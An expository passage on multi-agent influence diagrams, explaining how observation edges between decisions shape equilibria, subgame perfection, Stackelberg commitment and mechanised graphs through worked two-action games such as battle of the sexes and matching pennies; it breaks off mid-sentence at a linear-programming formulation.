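# Move order, commitment and leader–follower play in multi-agent influence diagrams

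## How a multi-agent influence diagram records who knows what

A multi-agent influence diagram is a graph of a game in the broad game-theoretic sense, where several agents make choices and each agent's payoff can depend on what the others do. The graph has nodes for uncertain events, decisions and payoffs, with arrows between them. An arrow into a decision means that the deciding agent knows the value of the node at the arrow's start when it chooses. The arrows between different agents' decisions therefore show whether one agent sees another's choice before making its own, and this alone can change which agent does better.

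Koller and Milch (2001) introduced the formalism in *Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams for Representing and Solving Games*. They extended the influence diagram, Howard and Matheson's 1984 method for setting out a single agent's decision problem, by dividing the decisions and payoffs among several agents. Their motive was largely computational. A game tree grows exponentially with the number of decisions, while a graph that shows which variables matter to which decision lets an algorithm break a large game into smaller ones. Koller and Milch (2003) published the journal version under the same title in *Games and Economic Behavior*. Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2021) added stricter notions of equilibrium and open-source software to compute them in *Equilibrium Refinements for Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams*, then interpreted the arrows causally in *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023). More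 recently, *A Principle of Targeted Intervention for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents a diagram for simultaneous moves alongside one for sequential moves to show how a designer can guide one chosen agent among several learning ones.

### Nodes and arrows

A circle or oval marks a chance node, an event that no agent controls. Its probabilities may depend on its parents, the nodes with arrows into it. A rectangle marks a decision node, which belongs to the one agent that picks its value. A diamond marks a utility node, a number that measures how well one agent does. No arrow leaves a utility node. An agent's total utility is the sum of the values of its utility nodes.

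Hammond and colleagues (2023) give an example with two warehouse robots. A picking robot fulfils orders and decides whether to move quickly or slowly. If it moves quickly, it breaks something with probability 1/3. A tidying robot decides whether to patrol. On patrol it repairs breakages, but it may also get in the picking robot's way. The diagram has a decision node and a utility node for each robot, and a chance node for breakage. The arrow from speed to breakage shows that speed affects the odds of an accident. The arrow from speed to the patrol decision is an observation edge, which means the tidying robot sees how fast the picking robot moves. No arrow runs from breakage to the patrol decision, so the tidying robot must decide without knowing whether anything is broken.

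An arrow into a decision node shows what the decision-maker knows when choosing, and an arrow into a utility node shows what the payoff depends on. Hammond and colleagues (2021) use dotted lines for information and full lines for everything else. Their example of a firm that hires through an algorithm shows that what a decision-maker observes can differ from what determines the payoff. The firm wants hard workers, so an arrow runs from the applicant's temperament to the firm's payoff, but none runs from temperament to the hiring decision because the algorithm cannot observe it. The algorithm does observe university attendance, so an arrow runs from attendance to the decision. No arrow runs from attendance to the payoff, because the firm does not value it for its own sake. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) follows the same convention for arrows into decisions in single-agent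 diagrams.

### From decision rules to equilibria

A decision rule assigns a probability to each action for every combination of values the agent might observe. "Patrol if the picking robot moves quickly, otherwise stay put" is a decision rule, and so is "patrol half the time, whatever happens". An agent's policy is the collection of all its decision rules. Each robot decides only once, so its policy is a single rule. In Koller and Milch's own example, Alice decides whether to poison a neighbour's tree that blocks her view of the ocean, and later whether to build a patio; her policy needs a rule for each decision. (Koller and Milch call this a strategy.)

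Once every decision has a rule, nothing in the diagram remains open, and it becomes a Bayesian network, an ordinary graph of random variables. The probability of any complete course of events is then

Pr(all values) = ∏ Pr(v | parents of V) × ∏ π(d | parents of D)

The left-hand product runs over the chance and utility nodes V, and the right-hand product over the decisions D, where π is the decision rule at each decision. An agent's expected utility is its average total payoff under these probabilities. Suppose the picking robot earns 5 for a quick order and loses 3 for a breakage. If it moves quickly and the tidying robot stays put, its expected utility is 5 − 3 × 1/3 = 4.

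An agent's best response is a policy that maximizes its expected utility given the other agents' policies. A slow order earns the picking robot 2. If the tidying robot never patrols, moving quickly earns the picking robot 4, so that is its best response.

In a Nash equilibrium, no agent can gain by changing only its own policy. In one such equilibrium, the picking robot moves quickly and the tidying robot patrols regardless of what it sees. The tidying robot receives 6 if everything ends up in good repair and loses 1 if it patrols. When the picking robot moves quickly, the tidying robot gets 5 by patrolling and an average of 4 by staying put, because something would stay broken a third of the time. The picking robot would do worse by slowing down if the tidying robot always patrols.

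This equilibrium is odd because the tidying robot's rule is to patrol even after a slow move, when nothing can be broken and patrolling only wastes 1. It is still a Nash equilibrium because the slow move never happens. Game theorists call such a plan a non-credible threat, and they exclude it by using subgames, the parts of a game that one can solve without the rest. A subgame-perfect equilibrium is a set of policies that forms a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, including those that play does not reach. In a subgame-perfect equilibrium of this game, the tidying robot patrols after a quick move and stays put after a slow one.

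A Nash equilibrium in policies of this kind may not exist if an agent makes several decisions and forgets what it earlier knew or did. Hammond and colleagues (2023) prove that at least one exists when all agents remember their past moves and observations. An agent that makes only one decision meets this condition automatically.

### Three diagrams for two decisions

Suppose two agents make one decision each, D1 and D2, and both decisions have arrows into both agents' utility nodes, so each agent cares what the other does. That leaves three possibilities for the link between D1 and D2.

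| Arrow between decisions | Agent 1 chooses | Agent 2 chooses | Form of play |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | without seeing D2 | without seeing D1 | simultaneous |
| D1 → D2 | without seeing D2 | after seeing D1 | sequential, agent 1 first |
| D2 → D1 | after seeing D2 | without seeing D1 | sequential, agent 2 first |

Hammond and colleagues (2021) give an example of each diagram. In the one without an observation edge, two governments have algorithms that each decide whether to launch a cyber-attack on the other government. In the one with the edge, two self-driving taxis must each stop in front of one of two neighbouring hotels, one expensive and one cheap, and the later taxi sees which hotel the earlier one has picked. The later taxi's decision rule therefore needs two probabilities of stopping at the expensive hotel, one for each choice the earlier taxi could have made. Without the edge,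 it would need only one.

The edge also changes what the agents need to know about each other. In Koller and Milch's terms, a decision strategically relies on another if the agent making it cannot work out its best decision rule without knowing the rule at the other decision. When the taxis choose simultaneously, each decision relies on the other. Once the later taxi can see where the earlier one stands, it no longer needs to know the rule that put it there. The earlier taxi still has to predict the later one's rule. For example, if the later taxi always heads for the expensive hotel, the earlier one does better at the cheap hotel. One can therefore solve the game backwards, starting with the later decision.

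A player who sees an action may still need to know the rule behind it. Koller and Milch describe a simple card game in which one player looks at a card and decides whether to bet, and an opponent sees the bet but not the card. The opponent can use the bet as evidence about the card only if they know how the player tends to bet with good and bad cards.

The table has no row with arrows in both directions because D1 → D2 → D1 would form a loop, and the graph must be acyclic. To see why loops are excluded, suppose each agent could see the other's action before choosing its own. If agent 1 copies agent 2 and agent 2 does the opposite of agent 1, no pair of actions satisfies both rules. If both agents copy, every matching pair satisfies both rules, so the rules don't determine which pair occurs. In either case, the product of probabilities given above doesn't define a distribution, so expected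 utility is undefined.

Representing agents that watch each other, like two drivers at a junction, takes more than two decision nodes. *Interleaved Information Structures in Dynamic Games* (2026) uses a related kind of network, whose nodes are the agents' optimisation problems at successive time steps. At each step, a pair of agents falls into one of four cases: both observe, neither does, only agent 1 does, or only agent 2 does. An observation links the observed agent's problem at one step to the observer's problem at the next. In terms of decisions, mutual observation becomes two arrows that form no loop, one from agent 1's decision at one step to agent 2's at the next, and one from agent 2's decision at the first step to agent 1's at the next.

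### Observation, clock time and game trees

None of these diagrams contains a clock. Suppose a firm seals a bid on Monday, a rival seals its own on Tuesday, and the buyer opens both on Wednesday. The rival moves later but learns nothing from it, so the right diagram is the one without an arrow, just as if both firms had written their bids at the same moment. (Whether human players treat an unseen earlier move in this way is a question for experiments.)

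Vonk, Gonzalez Soto and Kononova (2025), in *Graphical Models for Decision-Making*, illustrate this with a case of deterrence. A state threatens retaliation, and an adversary decides whether to attack. The threat comes first, but the state's relevant decision is whether to mean it. The adversary does not see that decision, so the two decisions are "effectively simultaneous". Vonk and colleagues use the same diagram, with an arrow from the state's decision to the adversary's, both for a version in which the adversary knows whether the threat is real and for one in which it does not. A multi-agent influence diagram should include that arrow only in the first version.

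The more familiar picture of a game is the game tree, also called the extensive form. A tree splits into one branch per action at every move, so it must put the moves in some order even where the order makes no difference. A dotted line joins the points that the moving agent cannot tell apart, and the joined points form an information set. For the sealed bids, the tree can split first on Monday's bid, with a dotted line joining the points at which the Tuesday bidder chooses, or first on Tuesday's bid, with the line joining the points at which the Monday bidder chooses. Both trees represent the same game, and a single influence diagram covers both, using the absence of an arrow between the bids to show what the dotted line shows in a tree.

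Koller and Milch translate a diagram into a game tree by taking the variables in any order that places each one after its parents, and branching on the values of each in turn. Two points in the tree that belong to the same decision are in the same information set exactly when the paths to them agree on the values of that decision's parents. Because more than one order may be possible, Hammond and colleagues (2023) treat the result as a set of trees, and prove that the translation preserves the Nash equilibria.

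The diagram is often much smaller than the game tree. In another of Koller and Milch's examples, a new road reaches a row of building plots one after another, and each owner sees only what has been built immediately to the north. The diagram grows linearly with the number of owners, while the tree grows exponentially. In asymmetric games, however, a naive diagram may be exponentially larger than the tree.

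Subgame perfection can also be slightly stricter in a diagram than in a game tree. Suppose the hiring firm cares only whether applicants have studied, so temperament no longer affects its payoff. The algorithm still does not observe temperament, so the information sets span branches of the tree and leave no smaller subgame. The diagram shows that temperament is now irrelevant to the firm, so we can analyse the hiring decision separately and rule out threats that subgame perfection allows in the tree.

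### What "causal" adds

In a plain multi-agent influence diagram, an arrow between two chance nodes may express only a statistical association. In a causal game, the arrows also represent cause and effect, so the diagram can be used to correctly predict the effects of interventions, in which someone outside the game forces a variable to take a value. Hammond and colleagues (2023) require these predictions to be correct whatever decision rules the agents adopt. An intervention can change variables downstream of the one it sets, but not those upstream.

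A second deterrence example from Vonk and colleagues shows the difference. A state is militarily strong or weak with equal probability, and it sends either an explicit or a vague warning. In one equilibrium, it warns explicitly only when strong, and the adversary attacks only when the state is weak. An explicit warning therefore implies that the state is strong, and the state's expected payoff given that warning is 1. If allies force the state to warn explicitly regardless of its strength, the warning no longer indicates whether it is strong, the adversary still attacks the weak state, and the expected payoff falls to 0. This calculation holds the decision rules fixed. If the agents learn of the intervention early enough to revise their rules, the payoff may differ, and the diagram needs extra nodes to show this.

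### Leader, follower and ties

A leader commits first, and a follower observes the commitment and then replies. A Stackelberg equilibrium is the leader's best commitment, given that the follower will reply as well as it can, together with that reply. The name comes from the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, who in 1934 described a market in which one firm moves before its competitors. Conitzer (2016), in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*, requires that the leader cannot go back on the commitment and that the follower sees it before moving. When the leader commits to a single action, Conitzer's impression is that most game theorists would simply see a different game, with a different structure of "who moves when knowing what". A diagram represents this game with an observation edge from the leader's decision to the follower's, and the equilibrium to look for is the subgame-perfect one.

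A leader can also commit to a decision rule, probabilities included, and here ties become important. Suppose a train ticket costs 2 and the fine for travelling without one is 40. If the railway commits to checking 5% of passengers, a passenger expects to lose 2 either way and is indifferent. Under the usual convention the follower breaks such ties in the leader's favour, so the passenger buys the ticket. Theorists call the result a strong Stackelberg equilibrium; in the weak version, ties go against the leader. As Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026), in *Pure or Unstable*, write it, the leader in the strong version obtains

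max over commitments σ, max over the follower's best responses to σ, of the leader's expected utility.

Assuming that ties are broken in the leader's favour usually makes little difference to the value the leader can achieve. If the railway checks 5.1% of passengers, buying a ticket becomes strictly better for them, at almost the same expense to the railway. Von Stengel and Zamir proved that, for almost all choices of payoffs, a leader who faces unfavourable tie-breaking can still get as close as it likes to the optimistic value. The exceptions include security games in which extra constraints on the defender may prevent it from making the small adjustment.

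The leader's exact optimal commitment is less robust than its value. Bulinski and colleagues call an equilibrium unstable if the follower has another best response that leaves the leader worse off. They prove that, for almost all payoffs, the leader's optimal commitment is unique, and that it is unstable exactly when it mixes actions rather than choosing a single one. Zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss, are an exception because every strong Stackelberg equilibrium in them is stable. A leader whose best commitment involves chance should therefore stop somewhat short of the theoretical optimum. The margin must allow for followers who slightly misjudge their own interest, since a follower that gives up a little of its own payoff may greatly reduce the leader's.

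## One two-by-two game drawn with and without an observation edge

A game with two actions per agent is enough to show what an observation edge can do. In the table below, agent 1 picks the top or bottom row (T or B), and agent 2 picks the left or right column (L or R). Each cell gives agent 1's payoff first.

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **T** | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| **B** | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |

Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge (2024), in *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games*, use this game to study commitment and credit it to a 2010 paper by Joshua Letchford and Vincent Conitzer. The game's diagram has two decisions, D1 and D2, each with arrows into both utility nodes, U1 and U2. The versions below have the same payoffs and differ only in the link between D1 and D2.

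### No edge

Without an edge between the decisions, each agent has two pure decision rules, meaning rules that leave nothing to chance. Agent 2's are L and R. For agent 1, T strictly dominates B because it yields 2 instead of 1 against L and 4 instead of 3 against R. Agent 2 can work this out, and its best reply to T is L, which yields it 1 instead of 0. The result is (T, L), with payoffs of 2 for agent 1 and 1 for agent 2. *Computational Aspects of Stackelberg Games* (Letchford, 2013) states that if repeatedly deleting strictly dominated strategies leaves a single pair, that pair is the only Nash equilibrium. (T, L) is therefore the only equilibrium here, even if the agents can randomise.

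Both agents would prefer (B, R), which pays 3 and 2. They cannot settle there, because if agent 2 played R, agent 1 would switch to T and collect 4. Agent 1 could promise to play B, but agent 2 would have no reason to believe it. Actually playing B does not help either, since agent 2 cannot see it and still plays L, which leaves agent 1 with 1. (Mishra and colleagues give agent 1 a payoff of 2 when it commits to B in secret, but in their own payoff table 2 belongs to (T, L).)

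### An edge from agent 1 to agent 2

Adding the edge D1 → D2 lets agent 2 see agent 1's action before choosing. Agent 2 would answer T with L, which gives it 1 instead of 0, and B with R, which gives it 2 instead of 0. Agent 1 can predict both replies, so it plays B and gets 3 instead of the 2 it would get from T. The result is (B, R), where each agent gets 1 more than in simultaneous play. The value of commitment to agent 1 is 3 − 2 = 1.

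Agent 1 still does better with T than with B in either column. It plays B because its own action now determines which column agent 2 picks. The tempting outcome (T, R), worth 4 to agent 1, is out of reach, since agent 2 would see T and answer with L. Agent 1 gains because it can no longer switch to T unnoticed. (A visible commitment to a mixture of T and B would earn it more still, but for that agent 2 must see the decision rule and not just the action.)

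### Agent 2's four decision rules

The edge also gives agent 2 more rules to choose from. A rule must now specify a reply to T and a reply to B, so there are four pure rules instead of two.

| | Always L | Always R | L after T, R after B | R after T, L after B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **T** | 2, 1 | 4, 0 | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| **B** | 1, 0 | 3, 2 | 3, 2 | 1, 0 |

Two cells of this table are Nash equilibria. In one, agent 1 plays B and agent 2 plays "L after T, R after B". In the other, agent 1 plays T and agent 2 plays "always L", which again results in (T, L). Agent 1 cannot gain by switching to B, because agent 2 would still play L and agent 1 would get 1. Agent 2 cannot gain by changing its rule, because 1 is the most it can get when agent 1 plays T.

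Randomised rules add equilibria but no new outcomes. Suppose agent 2 plays L after T, and after B plays R with probability q. Then agent 1 earns 1 + 2q on average from B, so T remains a best response if q is at most 1/2.

"Always L" is a non-credible threat, like the tidying robot's plan to patrol after a slow move. If agent 1 did play B, agent 2 would get 2 less from L than from R. Agent 2 is also worse off in this equilibrium, where it gets 1, than in the other, where it gets 2. The observation edge alone therefore does not establish leader–follower play, and predicting (B, R) also requires subgame perfection.

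### Finding the subgames in the diagram

The arrows alone are enough to locate the subgames. Hammond and colleagues (2021) start from a test of whether a node V can matter to a decision D. First, add a dummy parent to V that stands for a change in V's probabilities, or in its decision rule if V is a decision. Then suppose the agent knows its action at D and everything it observes there. If the dummy could still carry information about the agent's own utility nodes downstream of D, V is "r-reachable" from D. In symbols, with V̂ for the dummy, Uⁱ for the agent's utility nodes and Pa(D) for the parents of D, the condition is

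V̂ ⊥̸ Uⁱ ∩ Desc(D) | D, Pa(D)

where Desc(D) is the set of nodes downstream of D and ⊥̸ means that the graph allows a dependence. If V is not r-reachable from D, it cannot matter to D whatever the payoffs are.

With the edge D1 → D2, a dummy parent of D1 could affect U2 only through D1, which agent 2 already knows, but a dummy parent of D2 affects U1 through D2, which agent 1 does not know when it chooses. So, as with the taxis, only the first mover may need to know the other agent's decision rule.

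A set of nodes forms a subgame if it contains every node r-reachable from its own decisions and every node on a directed path between two of its members. The smallest subgame that contains a decision consists of D2 and U2. Any subgame that includes D1 must also include D2.

This part of the diagram yields two subgames, one for each value of D1. L gives agent 2 a payoff of 1 rather than 0 after T, but 0 rather than 2 after B, so "always L" is not part of a subgame-perfect equilibrium. Without the edge, agent 2 does not know D1, and a change in agent 1's rule can affect U2. Any subgame containing one decision must then contain the other, so the only subgame is the whole game and subgame perfection rules out no Nash equilibria.

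### Why one-way dependence allows backward induction

Agent 2's best reply to each action is the same whatever rule agent 1 follows, so we can find that reply first. Fixing the rule "L after T, R after B" turns D2 into a chance node with known probabilities, and agent 1 then chooses between a payoff of 2 from T and 3 from B. Starting from D1 would not work, because B gives agent 1 either 1 or 3, depending on agent 2's rule.

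The algorithm of Hammond and colleagues extends this to larger games. It draws a relevance graph, whose arrows show which decisions rely on which others, and merges decisions that rely on each other in a loop into one group. The resulting graph of groups never contains a loop. The algorithm can therefore begin with the groups that rely on no others, solve each as a game of its own, turn its decisions into chance nodes and work backwards. This never costs more than solving a game tree for the whole game, and it is often exponentially faster. (Readers who compare the diagrams should note that the 2021 paper draws an arrow from a decision to the one it relies on, and the 2023 paper draws it the other way.)

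All this depends on how agent 2 chooses its rule, as Hammond and colleagues (2023) make explicit. Suppose agent 2 only needs a best response to the rule that agent 1 follows. Against T, the best responses are "always L" and "L after T, R after B". Against B, they are "always R" and "L after T, R after B". The set of acceptable rules changes with agent 1's rule, so the dependence runs in both directions even though agent 2 sees the action. If agent 2 must instead choose a best response in every subgame, "L after T, R after B" is the only acceptable rule, and the dependence runs in one direction.

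Mistakes give another reason to reject "always L". Suppose agent 1 means to play T but plays B by accident with a small probability ε, and agent 2 sees which action occurred. "Always L" then earns agent 2 an average of 1 − ε, while "L after T, R after B" earns (1 − ε) + 2ε = 1 + ε. The threat stops being a best response however small ε is. Hammond and colleagues also define trembling-hand perfect equilibrium for diagrams, which keeps only those equilibria that survive some pattern of vanishingly small mistakes. (Errors in what agent 2 sees, as opposed to what agent 1 does, raise a separate problem.)

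The mistakes test can rule out an equilibrium even when no observation edge creates a subgame. In the cyber-attack game between two governments, mutual attack and mutual restraint are both Nash equilibria. If the other side attacks, a government loses 4 by holding back and 2 by attacking too. If the other side holds back, the government gets 0 whether or not it attacks. Any chance of an accidental attack therefore makes attacking the better choice, so only mutual attack passes the test.

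### The edge reversed

With the edge D2 → D1, agent 1 sees agent 2's action before choosing, so agent 1 has the four decision rules and agent 2 has two. T is better for agent 1 whichever action agent 2 takes. Agent 2 knows this and picks L, which gives it a payoff of 1 instead of 0. The subgame-perfect outcome is (T, L), the same as without the edge, because seeing agent 2's action never changes agent 1's choice.

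This diagram also has an equilibrium in which agent 1 benefits from a threat. Agent 1's rule is "B after L, T after R". Agent 2 gets 0 whichever action it picks, so R is a best response, and agent 1 then gets 4, the highest payoff in the game. Subgame perfection excludes this equilibrium because agent 1 would lose 1 by carrying out the threat after L. The equilibrium is also fragile, because it requires agent 2 to break an exact tie in agent 1's favour.

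Both agents therefore do best when agent 1 moves first and agent 2 observes that move. With other payoffs, the agents can prefer different move orders.

### Battle of the sexes: the first mover gains

In the battle of the sexes, two people want to spend an evening together, but agent 1 prefers a concert and agent 2 a film. With the payoffs Letchford uses for a game of this kind, agent 1 gets 2 and agent 2 gets 1 if both go to the concert, agent 1 gets 1 and agent 2 gets 2 if both go to the film, and both get 0 if they go to different places.

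If they choose simultaneously, the game has three equilibria: both go to the concert, both go to the film, or each goes to their own favourite with probability 2/3. In the third, they meet with probability 4/9, and each has an expected payoff of 2/3.

An observation edge in either direction determines the outcome. If agent 2 sees agent 1's choice, both go to the concert, and if agent 1 sees agent 2's choice, both go to the film. The first mover gets 2 and the second gets 1. Commitment is worth 0, 1 or 4/3 to agent 1, depending on which equilibrium of the simultaneous game is used for comparison.

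The second mover could try to avoid this by threatening to go to its own favourite regardless. The threat can work in a Nash equilibrium. If agent 2's rule is "film, whatever agent 1 does", agent 1's best response is the film, and agent 2 gets 2. Subgame perfection rules out this threat, because once agent 1 is at the concert, agent 2 gets 1 by joining agent 1 and nothing by going to the film. The first mover's advantage therefore depends on subgame perfection as well as on the edge.

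The two taxis that must each stop at one of two hotels are in a similar position, except that they want to be apart. Hammond and colleagues set the payoffs at 5 for a taxi alone at the expensive hotel, 3 for one alone at the cheap hotel, 2 each if both stop at the expensive one and 1 each if both stop at the cheap one. The game has three equilibria in pure rules:

- The earlier taxi takes the expensive hotel, and the later taxi always goes to whichever hotel is free. They earn 5 and 3.
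- The later taxi heads for the expensive hotel whatever happens, and the earlier one settles for the cheap hotel. They earn 3 and 5.
- The earlier taxi takes the expensive hotel, and the later taxi heads for the cheap one whatever happens. They earn 5 and 3.

Only the first is subgame perfect. The third leads to the same outcome, but under its rule, if the earlier taxi stopped at the cheap hotel, the later one would join it there and get 1 instead of 5. Even the later taxi can benefit from the edge, because if both chose simultaneously and randomised in equilibrium, each would pick the expensive hotel with probability 4/5 and expect only 2.6.

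### Matching pennies: the observer gains

In matching pennies, each agent chooses heads or tails. Agent 1 wins 1 from agent 2 if the choices match, and agent 2 wins 1 from agent 1 if they differ. In simultaneous play, the only equilibrium is for both to choose heads with probability 1/2, which gives each an expected payoff of 0. An agent that sees the other's choice before making its own always wins, agent 1 by matching it and agent 2 by choosing the opposite.

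Agent 1 cannot protect itself by tossing its coin, because agent 2 sees how the coin lands before choosing. If agent 2's rule even sometimes failed to punish heads or tails, agent 1 would switch to that side. Agent 2 must therefore reply correctly to both sides in every Nash equilibrium, so requiring subgame perfection does not rule out any of them.

### What an edge settles before the payoffs are known

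The payoffs from subgame-perfect play in the three games are as follows.

| Game | No edge | Agent 2 sees agent 1 | Agent 1 sees agent 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| T/B game | 2, 1 | 3, 2 | 2, 1 |
| Battle of the sexes | 2, 1 or 1, 2 or 2/3, 2/3 | 2, 1 | 1, 2 |
| Matching pennies | 0, 0 | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

Even without the payoffs, the direction of the edge shows which agent can adapt its action to the other's and how many rules that agent can choose from. It also helps to show which decision one can solve first, though this also requires the rest of the diagram. It cannot show which agent gains, because the diagrams in each column are identical.

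Koller and Milch give small diagrams in which the presence or absence of a link between the decisions is not enough to show whether one agent needs to know the other's decision rule. In one, neither agent sees the other's move, but agent 1's payoff does not depend on agent 2's action. Only agent 2 needs to predict the other's move, so one can solve the game in order, starting with agent 1. In another, from the story of Alice and the poisoned tree, Alice's neighbour cannot see whether she has poisoned the tree, but he can see whether it is sick. Nothing else about her action affects whether he should call a tree doctor, so he does not need to know her decision rule, just as he would not if he had watched her.

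The graph also shows only that one decision may rely on another. Koller and Milch prove that whenever their test finds a possible dependence, some choice of probabilities and payoffs produces it. A particular game with that graph may not have the dependence. In the T/B game with no edge, the graph allows each decision to rely on the other, but with the actual payoffs agent 1 plays T whatever agent 2's rule is, so only agent 2 needs to predict the other agent's choice.

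Knowing a little about the payoffs can narrow down who gains. If the simultaneous game has an equilibrium in pure actions, the first mover can play its part in that equilibrium. The follower will reply as before, provided it has no equally good alternative, so the first mover can do at least as well as in that equilibrium. Matching pennies has no such equilibrium, and neither does rock-paper-scissors, Letchford's example of a game in which committing to a single action does not help. In any zero-sum game, being seen can never benefit the first mover, because the follower could ignore what it sees and still prevent the first mover from getting more than the value of the simultaneous game.

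The observer has no such guarantee in other games. Letchford analyzes a game similar to the T/B game, except that all of agent 1's payoffs are lower by 1 and agent 2 gets 1 instead of 2 at (B, R). Agent 1 still gains 1 when agent 2 can see its action, but agent 2 gets 1 with or without the edge. If we lower agent 2's payoff at (B, R) further, to 0.5, agent 2 still prefers R after seeing B, and agent 1 still plays B. Agent 2 then gets 0.5 with the edge, compared with 1 without it.

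These results also require both agents to know that the edge is there. Suppose agent 1 in the original T/B game wrongly believes that agent 2 can see its action, while agent 2 assumes that agent 1 knows it cannot. Agent 1 plays B, and agent 2 expects T and plays L. They get 1 and 0, the worst outcome for both. No single diagram of the kind used here can describe this situation, because the agents disagree about whether the edge exists. *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs*, by Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward, points out that multi-agent influence diagrams usually cannot represent agents with different beliefs about the game or about each other's beliefs.

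## Commitment as letting the other agent see a decision rule

In the T/B game, agent 1 gets 3 if agent 2 sees it play B. Agent 1 can do better by tossing a fair coin to decide between T and B, if agent 2 knows about the coin but does not see how it lands. Agent 2 then expects 1/2 from L and 1 from R, so it plays R, and agent 1 gets 4 or 3 with equal probability, an average of 3.5. If agent 2 also saw the result of the toss, it would answer T with L and B with R, and agent 1's average would drop to 2.5. Agent 1 therefore does best when agent 2 observes its decision rule but not its action.

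The diagrams used so far have no arrow for letting agent 2 see agent 1's decision rule. An edge D1 → D2 lets agent 2 see agent 1's action, and without that edge the agents move simultaneously and agent 1 gets 2. Hammond and colleagues developed the mechanised graph, which adds a node for each decision rule, and Mishra and colleagues use it to represent commitment.

### Nodes for the rules themselves

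A mechanised graph adds one new parent to every node of an ordinary diagram. A decision D gets the parent Π_D, whose value is the decision rule at D. A chance or utility node V gets the parent Θ_V, whose value is the fixed distribution at V, which for a utility node amounts to the payoff table. Each rule node also has incoming arrows from the other new nodes that matter to the agent when it selects its rule.

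For the T/B game without an observation edge, the new nodes form this pattern:

Θ_U1 → Π1 ⇄ Π2 ← Θ_U2

Each agent's decision rule depends on its own payoffs and on the other agent's rule. Once agent 1 knows agent 2's rule, it has no further use for agent 2's payoffs, so no arrow runs from Θ_U2 to Π1.

The arrows show what an agent responds to, and a rationality relation specifies how it responds. For every combination of values at the nodes with arrows into Π_D, the relation lists the rules that the agent might adopt. The list must contain at least one rule and may contain several, since an agent can be indifferent between them. For an agent that plays best responses, the list is

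argmax over π of E[agent's utility | π, the other rules]

If each agent decides only once, the sets of rules that satisfy every agent's relation are exactly the Nash equilibria. Other relations describe other kinds of agent, such as one that plays a best reply in every subgame, or one that accepts any rule within a small ε of the best.

Π1 and Π2 form a loop, which an ordinary diagram does not allow. The loop is acceptable here because the relations are conditions that a pair of rules must satisfy together, not steps for drawing one rule node's value after another. Each pair that satisfies them turns the rest of the diagram into an ordinary Bayesian network. Several pairs may qualify, as in the battle of the sexes, or none, as in matching pennies if the agents cannot randomise. A question about a game with several equilibria may have a different answer for each one.

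The test for whether one decision relies on another, described in the previous section, also finds the arrows between the new nodes. For agents that merely play best responses, it needs an extra clause: a node also matters if it can change what the agent observes. In the hiring example, the set of best responses depends on the proportion of lazy workers, even though workers know their own temperament when deciding whether to go to university, so the proportion should not affect what a lazy worker does. If no worker is ever lazy, even an absurd plan for lazy workers does not lower the worker's expected payoff, so it can be part of a best response.

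### Expecting a rule and reacting to it

Mishra and colleagues treat commitment as an intervention on the leader's rule node, written do(Π1 = π1). Agent 1's rule now has a set value and no longer responds to anything, so every arrow into Π1 disappears:

Π1 → Π2 ← Θ_U2

The loop has gone, and one can solve the game in order, starting from the rule that agent 1 has committed to.

The arrow from Π1 to Π2 is present both before and after the intervention. In simultaneous play, too, agent 2's rule is a best response to agent 1's, and in equilibrium agent 2 expects the correct rule. But if agent 1 secretly switched to another rule, agent 2 would not notice and would carry on as planned. When agent 1 considers a switch, it therefore takes agent 2's rule as given. Under commitment, it takes into account that agent 2 will adapt. With r2(π1) for agent 2's best response to π1, agent 1 maximises

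- in simultaneous play, E[U1 | π1, π2], where π2 stays the same whatever π1 is;
- under commitment, E[U1 | π1, r2(π1)].

Suppose that in simultaneous play agent 2 expected agent 1 to toss the fair coin, and so played R. Agent 1 would then do better by playing T for certain, which would give it 4 instead of 3.5. Agent 2 can work this out, so it does not expect the coin. But if agent 1 commits to T and agent 2 can see that decision rule, agent 2 switches to L and agent 1 gets only 2.

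Hammond and colleagues describe the same distinction as one between observing a rule and setting it. Observing a rule means conditioning on it, which keeps only the equilibria in which the agent follows it. The T/B game has no equilibrium in which agent 1 tosses a fair coin, so no equilibria remain after conditioning on that rule. If an intervention sets the rule instead, the game can still be analysed, and agent 2 plays R.

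An intervention also assumes that agent 1's rule stays fixed. Once agent 2 has chosen R, agent 1 would prefer to play T instead of flipping the coin. The graph has no arrow that would allow this change, but it does not show what prevents it, which might be a contract, a reputation or an already programmed machine.

### The best mixture, and its cost to the follower

Suppose agent 1 commits to playing T with probability p. Agent 2 expects p from L and 2(1 − p) from R, so R is a best response as long as p is at most 2/3. Agent 1 expects 3 + p if agent 2 plays R and 1 + p if agent 2 plays L. It should therefore raise p as far as it can while R is still a best response for agent 2. At p = 2/3, agent 1 expects 11/3, or about 3.67. Just above 2/3, agent 2 switches to L and agent 1's expected payoff falls to about 5/3.

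| Agent 1's visible commitment | Agent 2's reply | Agent 1 gets | Agent 2 gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| T for certain | L | 2 | 1 |
| B for certain | R | 3 | 2 |
| T with probability 1/2 | R | 3.5 | 1 |
| T with probability 2/3 | R | 11/3 | 2/3 |

The value of commitment to agent 1 is now 11/3 − 2 = 5/3, compared with 1 when it could only show an action. Agent 2 gets 1 in simultaneous play, 2 when agent 1 commits to B, and 2/3 when agent 1 commits to its best mixture. As long as agent 2 plays R, raising p by 0.1 raises agent 1's payoff by 0.1 and lowers agent 2's by 0.2. Agent 2 would be better off if it could not see the rule and agent 1 knew that it could not.

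At p = 2/3, agent 2 is indifferent, and agent 1's payoff of 11/3 relies on the usual convention that agent 2 breaks the tie in agent 1's favour. If agent 2 played L instead, agent 1 would get 5/3, which is worse than not committing at all. This is the instability that Bulinski and colleagues found in mixed commitments generally. Agent 1 can avoid it here by committing to p = 0.66. Agent 2 then expects 0.68 from R and 0.66 from L, so it strictly prefers R, and agent 1 gets 3.66, slightly less than 11/3.

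### One linear program for each reply

The best mixture is harder to read off when the agents have many actions. The difficulty is that the leader's payoff jumps wherever the follower's best response changes, as it does here at p = 2/3. Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm (2006), in *Computing the Optimal Strategy to Commit to*, avoid the jumps by considering the follower's actions one at a time. For each follower action t, they look for the leader's best mixture among those to which t is a best response. If p_s is the probability of the leader's action s, and u1 and u2 are the payoffs of leader and follower, the problem is to

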